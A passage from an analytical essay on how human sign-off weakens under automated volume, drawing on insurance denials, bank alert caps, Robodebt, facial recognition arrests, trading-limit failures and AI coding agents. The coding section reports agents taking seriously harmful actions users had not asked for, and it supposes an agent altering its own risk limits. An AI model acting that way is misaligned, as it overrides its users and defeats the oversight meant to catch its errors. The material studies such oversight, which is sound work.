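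Cigna disputes this picture. In a July 2023 press release, Cigna (2023) blamed "media misrepresentations" and described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. On its page about the process, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it applies after the patient is treated, and that 94% of the claims are paid automatically. It also says the software only matches codes and uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

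That last point matters little for who decides, because a simple list can determine the outcome of a case as firmly as a complicated model can. The 94% figure is also consistent with the reported denials. If 300,000 denials were the other 6%, the system handled about 5 million claims in those two months. Because the payment rate measures how often the codes matched, it can't show how carefully anyone reviewed the claims that didn't match.

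Cigna's better argument is about what the doctors had to check. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in the lawsuit, Cigna says that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another. If the only question is whether a code is on a list, a very quick review could be enough. The patient's doctor can also resubmit the bill with a corrected code.

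The Cigna medical director's signature adds almost nothing to what the software has already done, but the patient gets a letter in which a doctor calls the test medically unnecessary. One patient, himself a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, even though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in the patient's favour seven months after the test. Appeals probably catch few mistakes, since Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

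No court has yet decided whether any of this was illegal. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim, which sought benefits under the law on employer health plans. The judge let some of the patients continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in their interests and had violated California's unfair competition law. The patients argue that state law requires a licensed doctor, not a computer, to judge medical necessity.

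By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). If those pages include logs of how long each doctor had a batch open, they could settle the dispute over the 1.2 seconds. The trial was due to start on 30 November 2027. Before then, the judge has to decide whether the two patients named in the filing can sue on behalf of everyone in their position, and both sides proposed to finish their written arguments on that question in March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and the same Cigna witnesses are testifying for both.

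### Caps and formulas chosen at the top

U.S. Bank had too many potentially suspicious transactions to review, so it made sure that nobody saw most of them. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. The bank's software scanned transactions and raised alerts, and investigators looked into the alerts to determine which transactions the bank should report.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from 2009 to 2014 the bank capped the number of alerts based on how many staff it had, not how risky the transactions were. The bank's parent company accepted the facts in this account as accurate. For a while, the bank also tested some transactions that had fallen outside the limits, and regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them, and sometimes as many as 80%. The responsible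 staff repeatedly asked for more resources and lower thresholds. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, also found that the bank stopped the tests instead.

Junior staff gained no authority here, because investigators could not dismiss or pursue alerts that never appeared. The people who set the caps made the decision, and they knew it was questionable. In 2009, the head of the anti-money-laundering programme warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". Bank officials hid the caps from their main regulator, and one employee left any mention of limited resources out of a meeting's minutes.

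The bank later found 24,179 alerts that it had missed in just the six months before it began to fix the problem, and these led to 2,121 reports of suspicious activity. That is about one report for every 11 alerts, a lower rate than in the earlier tests. The difference may be because the tests covered transactions closer to the limits, or because some reports combined several alerts.

If each alert had taken an hour to review, 32 investigators working six hours a day could have cleared them all in those six months. At $100,000 a year each, they would have cost about $3.2 million a year. The hour and the salary are illustrative, but the parent company's penalty was $528 million and the bank owed FinCEN another $70 million, so even a much larger team would have cost far less than those penalties.

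Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal charges for two years and then drop them if the company met the terms. In 2020, FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for doing too little about the programme's failings. Regulators rarely fine individual executives for such failures, but in this case at least part of the blame fell on someone with the power to change the caps.

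In Australia's Robodebt scheme, senior people also settled a huge number of cases with one rule, but they did it by removing a check. The government wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had earned more than they declared. It had each person's annual income from the tax office, but benefits depended on fortnightly income, so the software divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

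Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses their job, and correctly reports no income while claiming benefits from January to June. The software averages their pay over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The person then appears not to have reported A$1,000 of income in every fortnight they claimed benefits, and the software calculates a debt they don't owe.

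Before the scheme, compliance officers looked into mismatches like this, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the government largely left it to recipients to disprove the calculation, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The existing staff could hardly have done 50 times as many checks, even quick ones, and the scheme's planners didn't intend them to.

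The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced this decision to ministers and senior officials. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the averaging method didn't comply with social security law, but the scheme went ahead in 2015 without a change in the law. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Some frontline staff warned their superiors that the debts were wrong, with little effect. Robodebt is an example of the system-level bureaucracy that Bovens and Zouridis described.

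The government, and ultimately the taxpayer, bore most of the financial cost. A class action led to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred a number of people for possible prosecution or discipline. In 2024, the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct. The consequences for individuals were mostly to their careers and reputations, and came years after the first debt letters.

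### When disagreeing with a score needs permission

Frontline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, kept much more of their discretion. Since 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline have seen a computer-generated score from 1 to 20 when someone reports that a child may be in danger. The score estimates the risk that the authorities will later have to remove the child from home. Staff decide whether the county should investigate. For the highest scores, investigation was the default, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

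For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to find out how much the staff deferred to the software. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the displayed scores and the workers' actions.

The tool moved staff decisions closer to its recommendations. But staff were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They seem to have noticed that some scores didn't fit the other information they had, including the caller's account and the family's records. The lung radiologists described earlier could also go back to evidence that didn't come from their tool.

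This is better evidence that staff had real authority than a count of overrides would be, because the researchers could tell which scores staff should override. But the calls came from people and the software only scored them, so staff weren't dealing with large numbers of machine-generated candidates. With ten times as many cases, they might have had no time to notice that a score looked odd.

The rule about supervisors also shows how escalation can favour the machine's recommendation. A worker could accept a high score alone but had to persuade a supervisor to reject it, so accepting it was easier on a busy afternoon. There's a good argument for the rule, because a child could die if a dangerous case were wrongly closed. But a needless investigation also does harm, and the worker could start one without a second opinion. The county's leaders chose which mistake should be harder to make,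 so they had some authority over every high-scoring case without seeing any of them.

The study was academic research, not an inquiry into misconduct, and it blamed nobody.

### Police leads that became grounds for arrest

Facial recognition software gives detectives possible suspects by comparing a face from a security camera with a large collection of photographs and returning the most similar ones. Police departments commonly tell officers to treat a match as a lead that they must confirm before arresting anyone.

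In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a poor image of the thief to an old driving licence photo of Williams. A security contractor, who had seen the video but had not witnessed the theft, then picked him out of a set of six photographs. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

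The detective who requested the warrant, the prosecutor who agreed to it and the magistrate who signed it could each have stopped this. But their approvals weren't independent, because all three relied on the same match. Even the photo line-up added very little. A search through millions of faces tends to find somebody who looks like the thief, so it's not surprising if a witness then sees the resemblance too.

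Of the six cases, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that operators gain control. A detective who treats a match as an identification and presents it confidently may have more influence over the arrest than the prosecutor or magistrate who approves it. As with the analyst's "probable fuel depot", the approvers may see a conclusion without the doubts behind it. But the detective could have checked where Williams was on the day of the theft without understanding the software, and didn't have a queue of 600 suspects to get through.

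In a June 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to change its rules. Its police can no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition match or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence that links the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain a warrant. These rules shift some authority back to the approvers, because a prosecutor who sees no independent evidence now has a simple reason to refuse.

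Detroit's rules don't bind other police departments, and similar arrests have continued. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who has no connection to the Detroit case, after a facial recognition search and a photo line-up. He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In March 2026, it became public that a Tennessee woman had spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to link her to a bank fraud. Her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time. In both cases, the evidence that cleared the suspect was ordinary and fairly easy to check.

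### Where the decisions and the blame ended up

| Case | Who had to approve | Who seems to have decided | Who was held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure affidavits | Employees who swore to the facts | Managers who set the deadlines, using the loan records | Five companies; the head of DocX went to prison for fraud |
| U.S. Bank's alerts | Investigators | Managers who capped the alerts | The bank and its parent company; one former executive |
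| Cigna's denials | Medical directors | Reportedly, the people who wrote the list | Nobody so far; trial due in November 2027 |
| Robodebt | Compliance officers, until the scheme removed most of their checks | Ministers and senior officials | The government; 12 officials breached the code of conduct |
| Allegheny's risk scores | Hotline staff, with supervisors for some overrides | Hotline staff and supervisors, influenced by the score | Nobody; the study alleged no misconduct |
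| Detroit's facial recognition | Detectives, a prosecutor and a magistrate | Detectives who relied on the match | The city |

Junior staff gained formal authority only in the foreclosure case, where it was nearly worthless. Rule-setters gained the most at U.S. Bank, in Robodebt and probably at Cigna. This is a fairly strong pattern for six cases, but the way such cases come to light may exaggerate it. Prosecutors and class-action lawyers look for a policy that harmed thousands of people and an institution that can pay, so they tend to focus on senior decision-makers. One clerk's bad decisions over a year at a well-run company might not lead to an inquiry.

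Authorities mostly investigate failures, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often approval becomes perfunctory or how often software takes over a decision. Even in their own investigation, the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS said they had looked at too few files to estimate how many foreclosures shouldn't have gone ahead.

An organisation can, however, measure its own rate of missed cases. Measuring it matters more now that banks can have AI agents investigate alerts and close the ones that look harmless. An agent could look at every alert, which could make caps like U.S. Bank's unnecessary. But human investigators would be almost as unlikely to see the alerts it closed as the ones U.S. Bank never generated.

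Suppose an agent had handled the 24,179 alerts that U.S. Bank missed, and that each of the 2,121 reports came from a single alert. If the agent passed 3,000 alerts to people, including 90% of those that deserved a report, it would close 212 alerts that it should have passed on. The system would still seem to work very well, because investigators would have a manageable queue in which nearly two out of three alerts were worth reporting.

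The bank could look for wrongly closed alerts by having people reinvestigate a random sample of closed ones. Only about 1% would be mistakes, so a sample of 500 would contain about five, and tired reviewers might miss some. A sample of 5,000 would give a much better estimate, but at an hour each it would take 5,000 hours, more than the 3,000 needed for the investigators' normal queue. A bank that had bought the agent to save on staff would be tempted to shrink the sample or stop sampling. U.S. Bank had a test of this kind, and its managers cancelled it when the results were bad. The managers whose budget pays for the extra investigators probably shouldn't decide whether such a test continues.

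## Trading: automated orders, risk limits and ignored warnings

Trading firms stopped having people approve every order long before AI agents existed. When brokers dealt by telephone or on an exchange floor, a person handled each order. Now a trader can instruct a program to sell a million shares by the end of the day, and the program sets the timing and size of each sale. The trader's instruction is called the parent order, and the pieces that the program sends to exchanges are called child orders. A parent order can produce thousands of child orders, which nobody approves individually.

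Senior staff set limits on how large an order can be, how large a position a trader or firm can hold, and how much either can lose before trading stops. A manager who sets a $250 million limit on single orders has rejected every larger order in advance, however fast orders arrive. If the limits work, senior staff keep authority over the most dangerous trades even though they review almost none of them.

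### What the law asks of senior managers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires controls that reject an order if it would take the customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, exceeds suitable limits on price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The broker must control the financial limits itself, so a customer can't set its own.

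At least once a year, the firm must review whether these controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The chief executive therefore vouches for the limits rather than for individual trades. The rule was still in force in 2025. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports an SEC estimate that about 500 firms each spend 160 hours a year complying with it.

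Britain has similar rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have limits that prevent erroneous orders, and to test and monitor their systems. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a comparable rule, which defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides matters such as timing, price or quantity with little or no human intervention. The definition comes from MiFID II, the European Union law that puts much the same duties on firms in the EU.

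### 711 warnings and one button

Both British regulators fined Citigroup's London trading company over an error on 2 May 2022. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The order form had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the form created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

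The trader then checked a field that normally displayed the order's value. Its price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

The order form had two kinds of limit. A hard limit cancels an order, and the trader can't override it. A soft limit produces a warning that the trader can dismiss. A single pop-up listed 711 messages about both kinds, but showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without reading the whole list. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) says that 65 of the messages were about hard limits, so that one click dismissed the other 646.

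Reading all 711 messages at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes, but a few might have been enough. Most of the soft warnings were about orders for a single company that were above $50 million, or above 30% of the shares that usually change hands in a day. Either should have looked odd in a basket worth $58 million. The warning about the basket's total was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, because the system couldn't calculate one without the missing market data. A second pop-up did give a total, about $196 billion after the hard limits had removed some orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

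| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits cancel some orders | −58 | −$248 billion |
| The trading algorithm can't accept others because of missing data and closed markets | −7 | −$7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend others after selling begins | −242 | −$163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancels | 42 | About $25 billion |
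| Sold by then, including parts of orders that the controls later suspended | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls therefore stopped about 94% of the value, though some of that was luck because a few markets were closed for a holiday. The algorithm also helped by spreading the sales over the rest of the day, but it still sold about $100 million a minute. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

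The monitoring teams didn't catch the mistake in time. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders, though it phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software hid 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, much as U.S. Bank's caps had kept suspicious transactions from its investigators. The trader found the mistake while checking a junior colleague's work, and cancelled 20 minutes before that team sent an email.

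This trader could dismiss the warnings but didn't know what they were about, so it would be misleading to say that the trader had gained authority over a $444 billion sale. The people who chose which limits were hard and which were soft had more influence over the result. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the total value of a basket from 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft one. With New York's limit, the software would have cancelled the whole basket whatever the trader clicked.

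### Who could change the limits

Citigroup's senior managers didn't always control the limits either. One limit suspended trading in a share if its price moved 5% after an order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank's electronic execution desk raised this to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new level until after the May 2022 error. The FCA found that the old level would have suspended more of the orders.

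According to the PRA, derivatives traders made about 985 changes between January 2020 and February 2021 to a limit in the software that quoted prices to clients. Each change needed approval from an internal risk council, but the traders didn't know this and never sought it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so most may have been harmless. Still, the traders in practice controlled a limit over which the council had formal authority. Internal auditors also warned in 2020 that managers in part of the equities business weren't monitoring how often traders overrode soft limits.

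Within two weeks of the May 2022 error, Citigroup gave the London desk a $4 billion hard limit on baskets, cut the hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price limit to 5%. The two fines totalled £61.6 million. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, says the PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

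Firms can also keep human approval for a few unusual orders. After a 2018 error that cost it $2.7 million, Citigroup told the PRA that traders would need a senior desk head's approval to send an order with no price limit. A desk head can realistically check such orders if they are rare.

### 74 alerts about one trader

A risk limit works only if the software has an accurate record of the positions. In January 2008, Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, built up a €49 billion bet that share indexes would rise, although his desk's risk limit was €125 million. He had entered fictitious trades that seemed to offset the real ones, so his manager could check the desk's net position against its limit and see little wrong. The fraud had cost the bank €4.9 billion by the time it closed the positions.

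Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, lists 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. It links 39 of them directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly. In May 2007, for instance, staff noticed a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In July, they found a €7 billion transaction with a fictitious counterparty.

The control staff mostly followed their procedures, which told them to resolve discrepancies in the records. Kerviel explained the discrepancy, or cancelled or corrected the trade, and the discrepancy disappeared. The staff didn't check whether he was telling the truth or tell their superiors, even when the sums were huge, because the procedures didn't explicitly require either.

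The 74 alerts averaged fewer than one a week over about 20 months, but the several teams that received them also had other traders to deal with. Trading volumes had doubled in a year, and the office that processed the trades was short of staff. PwC (2008), the accounting firm that reviewed the bank's controls, found that a "lack of seniority" had made these teams less effective and that the bank had no systematic way to bring warnings together and send them to the right level. An employee who doubted Kerviel's story would have had to challenge a profitable trader without clear instructions to do so.

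Sending more alerts to senior people might not have been enough. In April and May 2007, managers two and three levels above Kerviel heard about anomalies in his accounts and didn't react. A monthly spreadsheet showed that his trades were tying up unusually large amounts of collateral. It went only to a manager five levels above him, whom the inspectors considered too senior to analyse it in detail, and not to his two immediate superiors, who might have recognised the problem. Accounting staff who were calculating the bank's capital requirements raised the alert that finally exposed him. They questioned eight of his trades by email and then met him in person.

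Unlike the Citigroup trader, Kerviel knew what he was buying and chose to buy it, so he controlled decisions worth billions of euros. But he got that control by deceiving his superiors. Nobody had delegated it to him or given him a machine that produced more trades than his superiors could review. The inspectors concluded that his superiors didn't know about the fraud, a finding to treat with some caution because it suited the bank.

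### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

At the American broker Knight Capital, senior people saw the problem almost immediately but couldn't stop it in time. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that in July 2012 a technician installed new trading code on seven servers but missed the eighth. Knight didn't require a second person to check. The eighth server still had an old function that could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough shares.

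When the market opened on 1 August, that server kept sending child orders for customer orders it had already filled. It produced 4 million trades from 212 parent orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight accumulated positions worth about $6.65 billion.

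The account combined trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. The technology team had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

Suppose an engineer needs one minute to notice a fault like this, five to reach a manager and ten to persuade the manager to disconnect the system. At $10 million a minute, those 16 minutes cost $160 million. An automatic limit avoids the delay. Without one, junior staff should be able to disconnect the system without asking, because a needless interruption usually costs far less than waiting for permission. Citigroup had a similar fault in May 2021, when its software generated more than a million child orders for one share. An IT team asked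 the execution desk for approval before cancelling the parent order, up to 18 minutes after the exchange had noticed the problem.

Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certification less than five months before the fault. It stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, not that its controls complied, and the chief executive didn't notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake. In its assessment, the firm had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the system that sent orders malfunctioned. A yearly signature on the limits can evidently be given as little thought as a signature on a single trade. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under the rule.

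### Why limits suit trades better than air strikes

Senior trading staff have given up control over individual orders but kept formal control over risk limits. In practice, that control is less secure, because a desk or a group of traders can change a limit without anyone senior noticing. This arrangement still seems to work better than the approval of air strikes, though how careful bankers are explains little of the difference.

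A computer can calculate the value of most orders before a firm sends them, and it can add those values up. The market access rule requires limits on a firm's total exposure, so a thousand small orders count towards the same limit as one large order. The Israeli officers who could risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike had no such limit on the total across strikes, and the number of people in a building was an estimate.

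Firms can also stop an order partway through and reverse much of the trading already done. Citigroup's loss was about 3% of the value of the shares it sold by mistake. Wrongly blocking an order usually does little harm, because the trader can correct it and send it again, whereas wrongly blocking a military strike could leave soldiers under fire. A hard limit that nobody on the desk can override is therefore easier to justify in trading.

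Size limits don't show whether a trade is sensible, however. If the Citigroup trader had sold $58 million of the wrong shares, the order could have passed every check, and so could the same order from an AI agent. The market access rule applies to orders whatever produces them, so a $4 billion hard limit would stop an agent from sending a $444 billion basket. But the agent could still make thousands of small, bad trades, and a limit on losses would stop it only after the firm had lost the money. An agent that could change its own limits, as Citigroup's derivatives traders did, could remove even that protection.

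## Software: who approves AI-written code

When a programmer uses an AI agent, the agent may need permission for each step, and a colleague usually has to approve the finished change before it enters the shared code. Agents have strained both kinds of approval, with different results.

### From a request to a release

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a payment page that rejects some valid cards. The agent reads the code, edits a file and runs the tests. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default stopped before running a command or changing a file and showed a prompt that let the programmer approve or refuse the action.

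Once the fix seems to work, it goes through the usual pull request, tests and approval by a colleague. Sometimes an AI reviewer also comments. After somebody merges it, the company deploys it, often to a small share of customers first so that engineers can withdraw it if payments start to fail.

Here the programmer is the operator, and the colleague who later reviews the code is the approver. The programmer's permission still matters because a command that deletes a database does its damage as soon as it runs, even if the change is never merged.

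### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic's own figures give an idea of how fast the load on reviewers can grow. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that entered production, The Decoder reports. In an October filing before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and that Claude made over 90% of code contributions in September (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*).

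Output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter if the two sets of figures count the same thing, which they may not. The filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes, and it doesn't disclose how much of the code reached production without human edits. Anthropic is also one of the heaviest users of its own product, so other companies have probably seen much smaller increases. The practice is spreading, though. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with some coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

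An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to review eight times as much with the same care, and 45 hours to review 45 times as much. So even if the real increase is a small fraction of the reported one, engineers can't keep reading everything as carefully as before. Anthropic already called review a bottleneck when its output per engineer had risen by 200% in a year, and its customers reported that reviewers only skimmed many pull requests.

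Formal responsibility for approving code has changed little. Anthropic's engineers still choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026).

### Why users accept 97% of requests

Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

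A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous, and users also refuse 300 harmless ones because they want the agent to do something else. A user who catches all 10 accepts 96.90% of commands and a user who catches only 1 accepts 96.99%, which is too close to tell them apart.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and takes this as a sign that they look more closely at plans. That's plausible, but plans also give people more to disagree about. A programmer might reject a good plan because they prefer another design, whereas few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

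An experiment commissioned by Anthropic is much better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a classifier instead of the user checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

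This is close to the test of real authority proposed earlier, in which researchers change one input to see whether the decision changes. Most testers' decisions didn't change, so their approval was perfunctory. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that a large number of candidates wears approvers down, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, the number of prompts can't be the main explanation for their approvals.

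The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with real customer data. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that can run for hours without interruption. Still, those two things are unlikely to account for a gap this large.

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone, 943 instead of 937. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Commands that were hard for the classifier to recognise seem to have been hard for people too.

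Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

### Who took over the permissions

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier can block actions, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Approval of routine commands has therefore moved from the user to the software and the people who configure it.

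Many operators had already given up that decision. By June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. These users had become rule-setters on a small scale, since one such rule could cover thousands of later commands.

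Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so Anthropic has taken back some of the discretion that users had given the agent. Users can switch to another mode, but a company's administrators can set the default for everyone or turn auto mode off. They can also list actions that the classifier must never approve, like the hard limits on a trading desk. To take one of those actions, a programmer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

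### Stepping in instead of signing off

Before the default changed, people already gave agents more freedom as they got used to them. In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, The Decoder reports. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News.

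These two findings are consistent, because a programmer who approves every step can refuse the next one, while one who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the more frequent interruptions as a response to something unusual. If so, experienced users have kept some control and use it more selectively. But they can interrupt only while they are watching, and the rate of interruptions doesn't measure whether they stopped the right actions.

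Growing trust may not explain the whole change either. Manual approval was the default, according to Anthropic's text, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, so some people may just have taken a while to change the setting. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once. He goes back to checking by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf. In effect, he decides which actions need his approval based on whether a mistake would affect other teams.

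### More reviewing, less writing

Permission prompts mostly involve one programmer and a machine, so pull requests are a better test of whether authority moves between ranks. This is especially true in open-source projects, where almost anyone can propose a change but only a small group of core developers can merge it.

In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to core developers and other contributors after GitHub released, in June 2021, a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type. The preview officially supported five programming languages. The researchers compared Microsoft-owned projects written mainly in those languages with projects in other languages, from a year before the launch to a year after. They defined core developers as the quarter of contributors who were most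 active before the launch.

After Copilot arrived, core developers reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits (saved changes to the code). The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. Changes also needed slightly more revision before they met a project's standards.

The most experienced people therefore took on more of the reviewing, and they kept the right to refuse changes. Junior contributors may still have gained some influence, because time core developers spend reviewing other people's proposals is time they can't spend building the features they think most important. Over time, the people who submit changes could shape more of the software's direction. That would be a much smaller shift than junior people deciding what to merge.

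The researchers couldn't see who used Copilot, so they relied on differences between programming languages. In 2021, Copilot completed lines of code, whereas an agent can write a whole pull request, so reviewers' workload could now be growing much faster.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024), a separate study of Copilot, found a similar increase of about 6% in core developers' reviews, along with more discussion of each merged change. More of the increase came from additional core developers reviewing code than from each one reviewing more. Projects seem to have coped partly by spreading the work, which is possible only while experienced people are available. Cuts in junior hiring could make them scarcer later.

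### Do reviewers become less careful?

People can review more changes without checking them properly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests over seven months of 2025. The table compares the first tenth of their reviews with the last tenth.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
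| Asked for revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half.

Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains this. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

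But better code could produce the same pattern without anyone becoming careless, because good changes give reviewers less to comment on and approvals need fewer comments than requests for revisions. The agents received updates during those months, and the study didn't measure the quality of their code. A reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did, which is a reason to doubt that improved agents explain everything. However, experienced reviewers may also have approved more because they had learned to give agents clearer instructions.

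Reviewers' approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell between January and June, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up that uses the same collection of agent-written changes, found that approval of the agents' changes kept rising while approval of human-written ones showed no clear trend. It also looked for signs of declining effort in the wording of comments, but half the comments had 11 words or fewer, too short for many measures of language to work.

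Companies could settle this for their own reviewers by planting a few known faults in pull requests and removing them before the merge, as the permission experiment did with dangerous commands. So far, the evidence that people approve without careful checking is much stronger for permission prompts than for finished changes. The people in Yu and colleagues' study withheld approval more often than they gave it, even in the last tenth of their reviews.

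### Amazon's disputed rule

In March 2026, Amazon appeared to have moved approval of AI-assisted code to more senior staff. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarised a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. The report cited an internal briefing that linked a series of outages partly to such changes.

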